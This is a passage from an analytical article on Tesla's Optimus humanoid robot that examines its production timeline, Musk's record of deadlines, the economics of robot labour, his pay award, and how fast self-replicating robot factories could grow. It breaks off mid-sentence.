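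Tesla is also preparing a second line at its plant in Austin, Texas. On the second-quarter call, it gave a target of ten million Optimus 4 robots a year there, compared with a million Optimus 3 robots a year in Fremont, according to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Ten million a year is about one robot every three seconds. Tesla has delivered about that many cars in its entire history.

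Tesla told investors on that call that it would accept slightly less efficient spending to move faster. This helps explain why it is planning a factory for Optimus 4 before it has finished the hand of Optimus 3. Tesla may have to replace new machines if the design changes again, but waiting for a final design would delay construction by a year or more.

### What Tesla reported in October

Tesla's third-quarter update, published on 21 October 2026, lists the status of Optimus as "Early Ramp". Tesla said it had built its first production-quality humanoids and that its manufacturing process could make a commercial product, although both the hardware and the process would still change. 虎嗅网 reported that Tesla disclosed no output, orders or revenue for the robot.

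It also left the robot's capacity blank. In the same update, Tesla gives installed capacities for its cars, including more than 550,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars a year in Fremont and more than 125,000 a year for the Cybercab, its new self-driving taxi, according to 苏. Since Tesla published a capacity for the Cybercab even though it is new, the most likely reason for the blank is that Tesla had not finished installing the Optimus line. The million a year that Musk mentions is therefore what Tesla designed the line to make, which it does not yet report as installed capacity.

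On the call, Musk said it would take "a year, maybe longer" to reach the full rate because Tesla was still working through different versions of the design, Owens reported. He said outside customers would have to wait until about the end of 2027 because of the hands, the robot's durability and its AI. Tesla's managers said most of the electromechanical design, apart from the hand, was close to final. The factory can therefore settle on tools for the legs and torso, which is real progress, but it cannot finish a robot without hands. Each new version of a gear or finger may also need new tools and another round of wear tests.

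Musk also expects to put Tesla's next computer chip, AI5, into Optimus around April 2027. Robots built before then will have an older chip, so Tesla may have to upgrade them or keep them for training.

Tesla can afford to build robots at the present rate without selling any. Building 500 a week at $60,000 each, roughly Counterpoint's estimate of the manufacturing cost, would cost $390 million a quarter. That is more than half of Tesla's third-quarter operating profit of $718 million, but the company also had $45 billion in cash and short-term investments. Building 20,000 a week at the same cost per robot would take $1.2 billion a week, and the $45 billion would last about nine months. Tesla needs much cheaper robots or paying customers, and probably both, before it runs the line at full speed.

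### When did production begin?

Some news reports put the start of production in August, but Tesla did not announce it until October.

The confusion arises partly because Tesla has had more than one line in Fremont. It was assembling robots on a pilot line there in May 2025, and Alvarez (2026) reported in *Tesla shares first look at Optimus pilot production line in Fremont Factory* that it released a first look at a pilot line a year later. A journalist could correctly say at any time since May 2025 that Tesla was making robots in Fremont. The high-volume line started later, since Tesla was still expecting production to begin there when it published its second-quarter update.

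An August start is consistent with Tesla's announcement, because the October update was the company's first report on the third quarter, which ran from July to September. Tesla was also making several hundred robots a week by September, more than a pilot line alone would probably make. Most plausibly, it built the first robots on the new line in late summer and announced production once some of them met its quality standard.

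### What Musk said in December

At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said he expected a useful Optimus, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026). The date was unchanged from October. *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026) points out that he didn't say how many robots Tesla would make. Without a number, he could describe almost any increase as production at scale.

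The schedule for the AI5 chip leaves little room for delay. Tesla expects the chip to enter production in the second quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). Tesla can put it into robots in April only if production starts at the beginning of that quarter and the first chips work.

If "at scale" means the full 20,000 robots a week, Tesla managers' target of 1,000 a week by the end of 2026 gives a rough idea of whether late 2027 is realistic. If they meet it, and output was 500 a week in mid-September 2026, output will have doubled in 15 weeks. Going from 1,000 to 20,000 takes another 4.3 doublings, so at the same pace Tesla would reach 20,000 at the end of March 2028. If the September figure was only 300, output would be doubling about every nine weeks, and Tesla would reach 20,000 in September 2027. Both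 dates are optimistic, because growth on a new line slows as it nears capacity.

Parts could slow it sooner. Musk told shareholders that mass production is 10 to 100 times as hard as designing a prototype. A million robots would need 14 million strain-wave gears, six times what the whole world now makes, 凤凰网 reported. Those figures imply 14 gears per robot and world production of about 2.3 million a year:

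2.3 million ÷ 14 = about 165,000 robots a year, or 3,200 a week

Tesla could not build more than that even if it bought every strain-wave gear on the market. It can increase its output several times over before it reaches this limit, but it cannot reach 20,000 a week unless gear makers expand production, or Tesla makes its own gears or uses another type.

Musk also said that no direct rival could mass-produce humanoids. AgiBot has built more than 15,000, which seems to contradict him unless he meant robots with hands as capable as Tesla's. Lambert thinks XPeng and Boston Dynamics are at least as far along as Tesla. Neither Tesla nor these two companies have yet shown that a humanoid can do factory work at a profit, so Tesla is not clearly behind its rivals in usefulness.

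### The record of promises

The table lists the main dates that Musk or Tesla has given for Optimus since 2021.

| Said | Promise or forecast | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Build a prototype | 2022 | Met |
| April 2022 | Start production | 2023 | Missed |
| September 2022 | People can buy one | September 2025 to September 2027 | Open, but Tesla's current date is slightly later |
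| April 2024 | Do useful tasks in a Tesla factory | End of 2024 | Missed |
| April 2024 | Sell robots outside Tesla | End of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2025 | Build several thousand robots | End of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2025 | Deliver robots to other companies | Second half of 2026 | Missed, now late 2027 |
| October 2025 | Unveil Optimus 3 | February or March 2026 | Apparently missed |
| October 2025 | Have a line for a million robots a year | End of 2026 | Partly met: most of the line is in place |
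| January 2026 | Start the first production line | End of 2026 | Met |
| October 2026 | Publish a video of unprogrammed tasks | About 21 December 2026 | Open |
| October and December 2026 | Deliver to customers and produce at scale | Late 2027 | Open |

In the February interview, Musk told Patel and Collison that he tries to set the most aggressive deadline he has about a 50 percent chance of meeting. If he succeeded, he would miss about half his deadlines. Of the nine dates in the table that have a result, Tesla met two, missed six and partly met one.

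That is worse than half, but nine is a small number. If each date had been an independent coin toss, the chance of two or fewer successes in nine would be

(1 + 9 + 36) ÷ 512 = 9 percent

Counting the partly met promise as a success raises this to 25 percent. The dates also aren't independent, because one unsolved problem, such as the hand, can delay useful work, sales and deliveries together. So the count alone doesn't show that Musk's deadlines have less than a 50 percent chance of being met. He was also talking about how he sets deadlines at his companies, and may be less careful with the dates he gives investors.

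Tesla kept its promises to build a prototype and start a production line, but missed all four that concerned useful work, thousands of robots or outside customers. If its deadlines had an even chance of being met, Tesla should also beat them about as often as it misses them, but it has delivered none of these things well ahead of time.

Tesla has also kept postponing its first deliveries to outside customers. In April 2024 it expected them in about 20 months, and in December 2026 it expected them in about 12, so it came only eight months closer in 32 months. At that rate, the first deliveries would take another four years, until around the end of 2030. This extrapolation is pessimistic, because Tesla now has a production line, which it lacked in 2024, and the date did not move between October and December. But to meet its current date, Tesla would have to progress about four times as fast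 as it has since April 2024.

### Tesla's other late products

Tesla has missed deadlines and started production slowly before, and still reached high volume. Musk wanted to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017. In the third quarter of that year, the first with any production, Tesla made 260. It reached 5,000 a week at the end of June 2018, six months late. In the third quarter of 2026, it made about 35,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars a week.

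Part of that delay came from trying to automate too much. Tesla had installed robots and conveyors that didn't work well enough, so it removed some and gave their work to people. Musk wrote in April 2018 that the excessive automation had been his mistake and that humans are underrated. Tesla may face the same choice if it tries to use Optimus robots to build more of them before they are reliable.

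The Model 3 also shows how ambitious the new target is. Tesla didn't make 20,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars a week until the last quarter of 2021, more than four years after the first Model 3 deliveries, and it used factories in two countries. Musk hopes one Optimus line will reach that rate in little more than a year. A robot is smaller than a car and needs less factory space, but more of its parts are new.

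Other Tesla vehicles have taken much longer. The company planned to start making its Semi lorry in 2019 and delivered a few in 2022, but began production on a high-volume line only in 2026. It promised a new Roadster sports car for 2020 and now plans to start production in 2028. One reason to expect Optimus to follow the Model 3 instead is that Musk treats it as central to Tesla's future and has given it factory space and money. But its technology is harder than that of any of these vehicles, as Musk told investors.

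The Cybertruck shows that demand can fall short even after Tesla is able to build a product in volume. The truck reached customers in late 2023, about two years late. Tesla can make more than 125,000 a year, but it sold only about 20,000 in the United States in 2025. According to 凤凰网, Musk said at the December meeting that Tesla would phase the truck out because the same labour and money would produce five times as many Cybercabs and ten times the profit.

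## What would one Optimus earn, and who would keep the profit?

If Optimus worked at half human speed almost around the clock, it could replace about $140,000 of American factory labour a year and cost its owner about $20,000. No humanoid does that yet. If Optimus does, Tesla will keep most of the difference only until rivals can offer a similar robot for less.

### Can one robot do the work of five people?

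Musk's estimate of five people per robot assumes that Optimus works at human speed and never stops. Even then, it would work 8,760 hours a year, only 4.4 times the roughly 2,000 hours that a full-time job pays for, including holidays and sick leave.

Robots do stop, and so far they are slower than people. A fairer measure is the human-equivalent hour, the robot work that replaces one hour of a person's work after allowing for speed, stoppages and errors. If a robot runs 80 percent of the time at half human speed, and its errors are no worse than a person's, it supplies:

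8,760 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 3,504 human-equivalent hours a year

A robot that worked at half a person's speed and ran 80 percent of the time would do the work of 1.75 people. To replace five people in the same running time, it would have to work 43 percent faster than a person. Even the estimate of 1.75 is generous by present standards. Half speed is the top of the range that UBTech gave for its robots, and 80 percent of a year is about 7,000 hours, more than five times the running time Figure reported for eleven months at BMW.

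The factory also needs work for the robot at night. Tesla wants to start with round-the-clock jobs, but many plants run only two shifts on weekdays, or 4,160 hours a year. At half a person's speed, a robot there would replace about one person, even if it never broke down during a shift.

### What an hour of robot work would cost

The cost of robot labour is

cost per human-equivalent hour = (price ÷ years of service + yearly upkeep) ÷ human-equivalent hours a year

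Nobody knows yet what Optimus will sell for or how long it will last, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose a robot costs $30,000, lasts three years and needs $10,000 a year for repairs, software and electricity. Electricity would account for about $300 of that if the robot drew 500 watts for 7,000 hours a year at American industrial prices. If it worked at half human speed, the work a person does in an hour would cost $5.70. At a tenth of human speed, it would cost $28.50.

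Production workers in American factories earned about $29 an hour on average in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Benefits and payroll taxes bring the employer's cost to roughly $40. For warehouse labourers who move goods by hand, *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026) estimates a full cost of $24 to $28 an hour, based on the bureau's median wage of about $18.38. The slower robot would therefore still save money in a factory but not in a warehouse.

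Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others the same. A supervisor costs $40 an hour and watches the robots whenever they run.

| Change | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None | $5.70 |
| The robot costs $60,000 | $8.60 |
| The factory runs only two weekday shifts | $9.60 |
| The robot lasts one year | $11.40 |
| One person supervises ten robots | $13.70 |
| The robot needs new $6,000 hands every month | $26.30 |
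| The robot works at a tenth of human speed | $28.50 |
| One person supervises two robots | $45.70 |

Doubling the robot's price has the smallest effect of any change in the table. Supervision has a much larger effect, because a robot working at half human speed needs two hours of watching for every hour of human work it replaces. If each supervisor can look after only two robots, the factory would do better to hire people. The slower the robot works, the more supervision it needs for the same output. At a tenth of human speed, even one supervisor for every ten robots adds $40 an hour, which brings the total to $68.50.

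The cost of errors depends on their consequences. Suppose a person handles 120 parts an hour, so a human-equivalent hour is 120 parts. If the robot misplaces one more part in every 100 than a person would, and each mistake costs $5 to fix, errors add $6 an hour and double the cost of the robot's work. If each mistake stops the line and costs $50, errors add $60 an hour, and the robot would not be worth using even if it were free.

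In the table's best case, the robot replaces 3,504 hours of labour worth $40 each, or about $140,000 a year, and costs $20,000, leaving a surplus of $120,000. At a tenth of human speed, the surplus falls to $8,000.

Tesla might not earn this surplus by cutting its wage bill. Musk told Patel that Tesla would employ more people, and that its output of cars and robots would grow faster than its workforce. Tesla would then recover the cost of the robots only if it could sell the extra output.

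### What humanoids rent for in 2026

Nobody offers humanoid factory labour for close to $5.70 an hour. The best evidence on prices comes from Agility, which had to publish its accounts before it listed on the stock market. According to The Robot Report, it charges $8,500 a month for a Digit 5, or $102,000 a year, including software and maintenance, plus a deployment fee. If a Digit supplied the same 3,504 human-equivalent hours a year, each hour would cost the customer $29 before the deployment fee.

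Sankar, whose firm invests in start-ups, calculates that a Digit costs about as much as warehouse labour if it works around 330 hours a month, or two shifts. That assumes it works as fast as a person. At half speed it would need to work 660 of the 730 hours in an average month.

On paper, renting out a Digit is very profitable. Over five years, Agility would collect $535,000 per robot and spend about $240,000, including $150,000 for parts. It expects parts to cost $75,000 per robot once it builds 1,000 a year, and $30,000 at 10,000 a year.

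Agility was far from that in 2025. Its accounts show $1.8 million in sales and an operating loss of $140 million. Nearly two thirds of the sales were to related parties, such as its own investors. According to The Robot Report, Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, about as many as 32 employees work in a year.

Agility also has orders worth more than $300 million, but they come from one customer that wants 1,000 robots for three years. Agility has promised to give the customer warrants (rights to buy Agility shares) as the robots enter service, so the true price is below $8,500 a month. The five-year life is uncertain too. In 2025 Agility wrote $2.8 million off the value of its equipment, which is mostly robots and was valued at $15.9 million at the end of the year. Sankar suspects that Agility was retiring older models early.

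Other rental prices have little to do with factory work. AgiBot rents out humanoids in Europe from 899 euros (about $1,027) a day, or $128 an hour for an eight-hour event. Customers want them for company galas, trade shows and live streams, according to PYMNTS's *Consumers Won’t Buy Robots. They’ll Rent Them*. These customers are paying for novelty, which will fade as robots become common.

At the other extreme, eWeek's *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?* reports that 1X offers its NEO household robot for $20,000 or $499 a month. At the monthly rate, a NEO that saved a household an hour of housework a day would cost about $16 for each hour saved. Few households would pay someone $40 an hour to fold laundry, so home robots will probably have to stay cheap.

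### Why cheap robots could mean small profits

Musk needs Optimus to be cheap to make, so that robots can multiply, but expensive to buy or rent, so that Tesla makes a fortune. Competition makes it hard to keep the price far above the cost for long.

Suppose Tesla rents out a robot that costs $20,000 a year to provide and saves a factory $140,000. At a rent of $100,000, the factory gains $40,000 and Tesla gains $80,000. A rival with the same costs could offer a similar robot for $90,000 and still make a large profit. Tesla would have to match it, and the two could keep undercutting each other until the rent covered little more than the cost and an ordinary return on the money invested. At a 10 percent return on a $30,000 robot, that rent would be $23,000. The factory would then keep $117,000 of the $140,000, until its own competitors rented robots and forced it to lower its prices.

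Self-replication would speed this up. If robots supplied most of the labour for making robots, a rival would no longer need a large trained workforce to build a factory. A customer could use Optimus robots to build a competing model, unless Tesla refused to sell to such customers or forbade it in the contract. Rivals could also use their own robots to build more.

Innovators usually keep only a small part of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90 percent in the 2010s, and many of their manufacturers lost money or went bankrupt. But some companies do much better. Apple has earned high profits on phones for well over a decade, although rivals sell cheaper ones,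 because customers value its software and find it inconvenient to switch.

Musk told Patel that companies consisting purely of AI and robots would vastly outperform companies that still had people in the loop. If so, Tesla could also profit by keeping the robots, making goods with them and undercutting ordinary manufacturers. That would work while few other companies had such robots. Once several had them, they would compete on the price of the goods instead of the price of the robots.

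### What could protect Tesla's profit?

To earn large profits for many years, Tesla needs something that rivals can't easily copy or buy. Mowshowitz largely accepts Musk's plan for training the robots but writes, "I don't see why Elon has the edge." If AI can soon do anything a person does at a computer, as Musk expects, other companies will have that kind of AI too, and their robots can also learn through practice. Mowshowitz adds that Musk avoided saying much about his competitors.

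Tesla argues that no other company combines AI for the physical world, a capable hand and mass production. In October 2025 Musk said that a start-up would not know how to make a humanoid without an immense amount of manufacturing technology, according to The Motley Fool's transcript. Vaibhav Taneja, the finance chief, said that engineers who once worked on Tesla's car drive units now work on Optimus's actuators.

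AI is probably the weakest part of this case. Musk said that most of the intelligence Tesla developed for its cars transfers to Optimus, but Tesla has no comparable stream of training data for robots. Physical Intelligence already writes software for many kinds of robot, so a company with good hardware may not have to develop its own. Data would protect Tesla from competitors only a little more. An Academy of 20,000 robots would cost about $1.2 billion at Counterpoint's estimate of $60,000 each, which Hyundai and other large companies could also afford. Robots working for customers could give Tesla a more lasting lead, but Agility already has outside customers and Tesla doesn't yet.

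Patents might delay rivals. Tesla has applied for one on Optimus's hand, but a patent covers a particular design and expires after about 20 years. Engineers built tendon-driven hands long before Tesla did, so a rival could build one too and route the cables differently. Musk has not relied much on patents. In 2014 he promised that Tesla would not sue anyone who used its electric-car patents in good faith.

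Manufacturing is Tesla's strongest advantage. It has most of a production line for a million robots a year, and $45 billion in cash and short-term investments. Agility's merger with a listed shell company in November 2026 brought in about $465 million (Rojas, 2026, *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*), about 1 percent of Tesla's total. The ban on new foreign models also protects Tesla from Chinese rivals in the United States. But $201 million of Agility's money came from a group of investors led by Foxconn, which assembles iPhones. If contract manufacturers like Foxconn decide to build humanoids by the million, start-ups could reach high volumes without building their own factories.

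If scarce parts or materials, such as roller screws or magnets, limit how many robots anyone can build, robot makers will bid up the prices of those inputs, and some of the profit will go to the suppliers. Tesla can keep that share only by producing the inputs itself.

Tesla could also try to tie customers in through software. Customers who buy Agility's Digit outright pay about $200,000, then $36,000 a year for software and maintenance that cost Agility about $15,000, by Sankar's account. On a million robots, that $21,000 margin would come to $21 billion a year. But humanoids are meant to fit into workplaces built for people, so a factory could switch to a rival's humanoids without rebuilding its line. That would make leaving Tesla easier than replacing a specialised machine.

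Tesla could therefore have several very profitable years in the United States if it solves the hand and the software before its rivals do, but nothing it has now would clearly protect those profits for decades.

### Do the trillions add up?

In January 2025, Musk predicted that Optimus could bring in more than $10 trillion in long-term revenue, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla would have to sell 333 million robots at $30,000 each to reach $10 trillion. At their planned rates, the Fremont line would take 333 years to make that many, and the Austin line about 33. If Musk meant $10 trillion a year, Tesla would have to sell 333 million robots every year.

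That July he gave a larger figure, saying Tesla's revenue would be $30 trillion a year if it made a billion robots a year and sold each for about $30,000. eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts $30 Trillion From Tesla’s Robots, Calls AI ‘Supersonic Tsunami’* (2025) reports that he called this hypothetical, said he was "just guessing" at the price, and admitted there was a long way to go. That revenue would be about a quarter of the world's output in 2025, and a billion robots is a thousand times what the Fremont line could make in a year.

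The price is the weak point. If each robot lasted three years, sales of a billion a year would put three billion in service. If each did the work of 1.75 people, together they could do the work of 5.25 billion, but the world has only about 3.6 billion workers. Unless the world found much more work to do, the last robots sold would have little to do, and Tesla would have to cut its price to sell them. At $10,000 each, a billion robots would bring in $10 trillion.

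Musk also spoke of a market for 20 billion robots. At a billion new robots a year, that many would be in use only if each lasted 20 years. Morgan Stanley forecasts a much smaller market, which all makers would have to share. It expects the humanoid market to reach $5 trillion by 2050, with perhaps a billion robots in use, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says Optimus robots will make up 80% of Tesla’s value*.

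In September 2025, Musk posted the claim in Rogelberg's title, that Optimus will make up 80 percent of Tesla's value. That would make Optimus worth four times as much as the rest of the company, which could happen because the robot business grows or because the car business collapses. Cars brought in about three quarters of Tesla's revenue at the time, according to Axios' *Musk*. A few days earlier, the investment firm ARK had said that self-driving taxis could make up 90 percent of Tesla's value by 2029. The two shares add up to more than 100 percent, so they cannot both be right for the same date, but Musk gave no date for his.

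Musk's claim could require Optimus to earn $340 billion a year. This assumes that Tesla reaches the $8.5 trillion value set by the top target in his pay award, that Optimus accounts for 80 percent of it, or $6.8 trillion, and that investors pay $20 for each dollar of yearly profit. Tesla's planned Austin line could keep 30 million robots in service if each lasted three years, so each robot would have to earn a profit of about $11,300 a year. That is well below the $120,000 surplus in the best case above, but almost four times the $3,000 Tesla would earn if competition pushed rents down to $23,000.

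### The million robots in Musk's pay award

Musk has a personal stake in these forecasts. On 6 November 2025, Tesla shareholders approved a new pay award for him, with 77 percent of the votes cast for or against it in favor. Meridian's *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025) explains that the award could give him about 12 percent of the company, in 12 equal blocks of shares. To earn the first block, he has to raise Tesla's market value to $2 trillion, from about $1 trillion at the time, and meet any one of 12 operational goals. Each further block requires a higher market value and one more goal.

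One of the goals is "1 Million Bots Delivered" by September 2035. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) defines a "Bot" as any robot or other mobile product, except a vehicle, that uses artificial intelligence and is made by or for Tesla. It doesn't need legs, hands or any particular skill, and the award sets no minimum price. Under a literal reading, a million small robotic toys might count, though Tesla's board has to interpret the goal in good faith and in line with the award's purpose.

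A robot counts as "delivered" when control of it first passes to a third party, so the robots that Tesla keeps for its factories and its Academy don't count. This gives Musk a reason to sell robots that Tesla might otherwise use to build more robots. Robots that Tesla rents out might not count either, if it uses the same terms as Agility. Agility accounts for its rentals as a service, because the customer pays for the work and doesn't control a specific robot. However, the definition of "delivered" also allows similar measures that Tesla uses in its financial statements.

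The reward for reaching the goal could be very large. Meridian's figures imply a share price of about $619 at a market value of $2 trillion. Musk has to give up $334.09 per share, the price when Tesla made the award, so the first block would be worth:

($619 − $334) × 35.3 million shares = about $10 billion

He could instead earn that block by meeting any of the other 11 goals, such as bringing the total number of cars Tesla has ever delivered to 20 million. Only the last block requires all 12 goals.

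In an interview that Tesla filed with regulators, its chair, Robyn Denholm, said that Musk "gets nothing if he doesn't perform against the goals." But three years after the grant, the award lets him earn shares on market value alone if an event outside Tesla's control has seriously harmed its ability to reach one of the robot or self-driving goals. The agreement's possible examples include government action that restricts the robots' supply chain, so Chinese limits on magnet exports might qualify.

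Half of each test is thus Tesla's market value, which optimistic forecasts can raise before any robot does useful work. The award limits this by using average market values over six months and over 30 days, so a brief jump in the share price isn't enough. Musk also cannot own the shares outright until March 2033 at the earliest, and by then investors should know much more about whether the robots work.

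### Votes and a "robot army"

Musk says he wants the award for its votes rather than its money. On the October 2025 call, he asked whether shareholders could oust him after he built "this enormous robot army". He wanted "a strong influence" over it but not control, and said he needed a percentage of the vote in the mid-twenties. He said it should still be possible to fire him if he went insane, a remark that Bloomberg Law's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) also quotes.

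Musk can vote each block of shares once he earns it, years before he can sell it. In April 2026 Tesla registered almost 304 million shares for his 2018 pay award, which would bring him closer to his target by raising his stake from roughly 13 percent to about 20. The full 2025 award would take it above 25 percent.

Musk first told investors that Optimus was an "infinite money glitch" on that October call, 15 days before they voted. The more robots shareholders expected Tesla to build, the stronger his argument for more control over those robots. His forecasts could still be right, and he would lose a great deal if Optimus failed. But investors should give more weight to robots delivered and money earned than to his estimates of either.

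## How fast could robots that build robots multiply?

If robots did all the work of making robots, including in mines and machine-tool factories, their number could probably double every four months to two years once the right factories existed. If they did only the 10 to 20 percent of factory work that Musk guessed for Optimus 3, the same human workforce would make 11 to 25 percent more robots, a one-time gain rather than continued doubling.

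### Musk's three exponentials

Musk told Patel that robots making robots would combine with his three trends, in digital intelligence, AI chips and dexterity, to create a "recursive multiplicative exponential".

Multiplying exponentials together gives a faster exponential, not a new kind of growth. Musk gave no doubling times, but suppose that each of the three doubles every two years. After t years their product has grown by a factor of

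2^(t/2) × 2^(t/2) × 2^(t/2) = 2^(3t/2)

The product keeps doubling every eight months for as long as the three trends last. Even that may overstate the pace. Better chips are part of why digital intelligence improves, so multiplying the two partly counts the same progress twice. Dexterity also can't usefully double many times, because there is little left to gain once a robot handles a screw as well as a person does.

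The word "recursive" adds something more. In the simplest case, each robot adds to the total at a fixed rate g:

new robots per year = g × number of robots

This is ordinary exponential growth too, like compound interest. The number of robots grows faster than exponentially only if g itself rises.

One reason g might rise is that engineers keep improving the robots. Suppose g starts at a rate that would double the number of robots in two years, and then rises in step with Musk's product. The number of robots would double 3.4 times in the first two years and 30 times in the first four, which would turn a thousand robots into more than a trillion. Long before that, improving the robots would stop speeding up production, because even a robot with perfect hands has to wait for a casting to cool and for a grinder to finish a gear.

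Another possibility is that g rises with the number of robots:

new robots per year = k × number of robots × number of robots

Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three months, so the number becomes infinite after two years. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation can hold only for a while.

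*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents an economic model with such a singularity. In the model, production generates data, the data make further automation possible, and the economy reinvests in capital. Each additional piece of data helps less than the last, but data never wear out, and output still becomes unbounded in finite time. Tesla hopes for a similar loop at its Optimus Academy. But the model requires every tenfold increase in output to multiply productivity by the same factor. NVIDIA's EgoScale project made steady gains from more video, but those gains were in a robot hand's accuracy and don't show how much faster the robot would build anything.

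### How long would one doubling take?

If labour were the only thing robots needed to make more robots, the doubling time would be

0.69 × hours of work to make one robot ÷ hours of work one robot supplies a year

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, which appears because each new robot starts helping to build others as soon as it is finished. A robot that works at half human speed almost around the clock supplies about 3,500 human-equivalent hours a year. If making a new robot takes 500 of these hours, the number of robots doubles in 0.1 years, or about five weeks.

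Tesla hasn't published how many hours of labor it takes to build an Optimus, but 500 is a reasonable guess for the robot and its parts. Tesla employed about 125,000 people at the end of 2024 and delivered 1.8 million cars that year, which is roughly 140 hours per car, not counting work at suppliers. Final assembly takes much less. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories making ten million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers. At 2,000 hours a year each, that is 8 to 24 hours per robot.

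A five-week doubling also assumes that everything except labour is already there. To keep doubling, the robots would also have to double the number of factories, grinding machines, mines and power stations. If building each robot and its share of that infrastructure takes 10,000 hours of work, doubling takes two years.

Robots also wear out, and the survivors have to replace them before the total can grow:

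growth rate = hours supplied a year ÷ hours to make one − share that wears out each year

The table shows the resulting doubling times. A robot that supplies 20,000 hours in its life lasts 5.7 years at 3,500 hours a year.

| Hours to make one robot | No robots wear out | Robots last 5.7 years on average | Robots last 3 years on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.1 weeks | 5.3 weeks | 5.4 weeks |
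| 2,000 | 4.8 months | 5.3 months | 5.9 months |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 4 years | 42 years |

A robot that lasts three years supplies 10,500 human-equivalent hours of work. If a robot takes 10,000 hours to make, that is barely enough to replace itself, so wear nearly stops growth, but wear makes almost no difference if a robot takes only 500 hours. A robot that wore out after a month of use, as Musk worried Optimus might, would supply about 300 hours, too few to replace itself even if a robot took only 500 hours to make.

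Today's robots are also slower than these figures assume. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* estimates that they typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people. Such a robot, working 20 hours a day, would supply 730 to 2,400 human-equivalent hours a year. Ignoring wear, the doubling time would be seven weeks to six months if a robot took 500 of those hours to make, and about three to ten years if it took 10,000.

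Delays matter as well, because a half-built factory produces nothing. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts on how fast an automated economy could grow, works through a simple case in which output becomes useful only after a fixed delay:

growth rate = growth rate without delay × e^(−growth rate × delay)

If the number of robots would otherwise double every five weeks, a six-month delay lengthens the doubling time to 16 weeks, and a two-year delay to eight and a half months. With the two-year delay, making the robots twice as productive would shorten the doubling time only to about seven months. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory takes six to nine months in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla avoided much of that delay in Fremont by converting a car factory, but it has a limited number of car factories to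 convert.

### Von Neumann's machine

The theory of machines that copy themselves goes back to the 1940s, when John von Neumann set out to show how such a machine could be organised without contradiction. A common objection was that the machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on for ever. Von Neumann's machine avoids this by following the description as instructions for building a new machine, then copying the description into the new machine without interpreting it. Living cells use DNA in much the same way.

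NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes two of von Neumann's models of self-replicating machines. In the kinematic model, a machine moves about in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks it against its instructions, and either joins it to the copy or throws it back. Von Neumann described this machine only informally. His rigorous proof used a second model, a grid of cells that can each be in one of 29 states and change according to the states of their neighbours. He proved that a pattern in this grid can build any machine from a very broad class, including itself.

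The proof removes the logical objection, but it gives no growth rate, and the kinematic model assumes that the parts are already available. Von Neumann saw that complicated enough parts would make the problem trivial. The NASA team gave the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into a second, otherwise complete robot. Similarly, a future video of one Optimus assembling another from finished hands, actuators and circuit boards would show good dexterity but very little self-replication.

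### NASA's factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education brought engineers to the University of Santa Clara to plan advanced automation in space. One team designed a factory that would grow from a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon. Its robots would melt lunar soil into a floor, dig up more soil, extract the elements they needed, form them into parts, and use the parts to expand the factory. After a year of unpacking, the seed would make its own weight in new machinery every working year.

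If each factory built its own copy, there would be 512 factories after ten working years. If all the factories worked together on one copy at a time, each copy would be finished and start helping sooner, and there would be 12,367 factories, which could make about 1.2 million tons a year. This is ordinary exponential growth with continuous compounding, though the team called it "fast exponential" growth. The total grows by a factor of 2.72 a year instead of 2 and doubles every 8.3 months. The 0.69 in the doubling-time formula also assumes continuous compounding. The team's table allows two calendar years for each working year, so reaching 12,367 factories would take 20 calendar years.

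Such growth depends on closure, the share of what a new system needs that the existing one can supply. NASA divided closure into matter, energy and information. The factory also has to make enough of each item, and make it fast enough. Engineers would look for gaps and add machines to fill them, but those machines need parts too. The list of parts would never end if each kind required one or more new kinds on average, but if each required 0.9, a list of 1,000 kinds would grow to 10,000 and stop.

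Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that 90 to 96 percent closure was possible for certain products. Engineers called the rest "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that a body needs in small amounts but cannot make. They included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little and are hard to produce. For Optimus the list would probably include chips, magnets and roller screws. A factory that needs vitamin parts can still grow, but their supply has to grow as fast as the factory does. If the 100-ton seed grew a thousandfold at 96 percent closure, it would need about 4,000 tons of them from outside.

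Vitamin parts are much easier to buy on Earth than on the Moon, but robots that depend on them can multiply only as fast as the suppliers expand. The NASA team wrote that nobody knew how small a fully self-sufficient machine economy could be. Musk's guess is a million robots with a gigawatt of solar power. At about 60 kilograms each, the robots alone would weigh about 600 times as much as NASA's seed.

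Robert Freitas, who co-edited the NASA study, and Ralph Merkle surveyed the subject in their 2004 book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They sorted possible designs along 137 dimensions, including the parts and information that a machine receives from outside. In their classification, self-replication is a matter of degree, so a company can truthfully describe very different machines as copying themselves.

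### What 10 to 20 percent would do

Musk's guess that Optimus 3 could do 10 to 20 percent of the human work in a Tesla factory is an estimate of closure for labour. If the number of human workers stays the same, output can grow to

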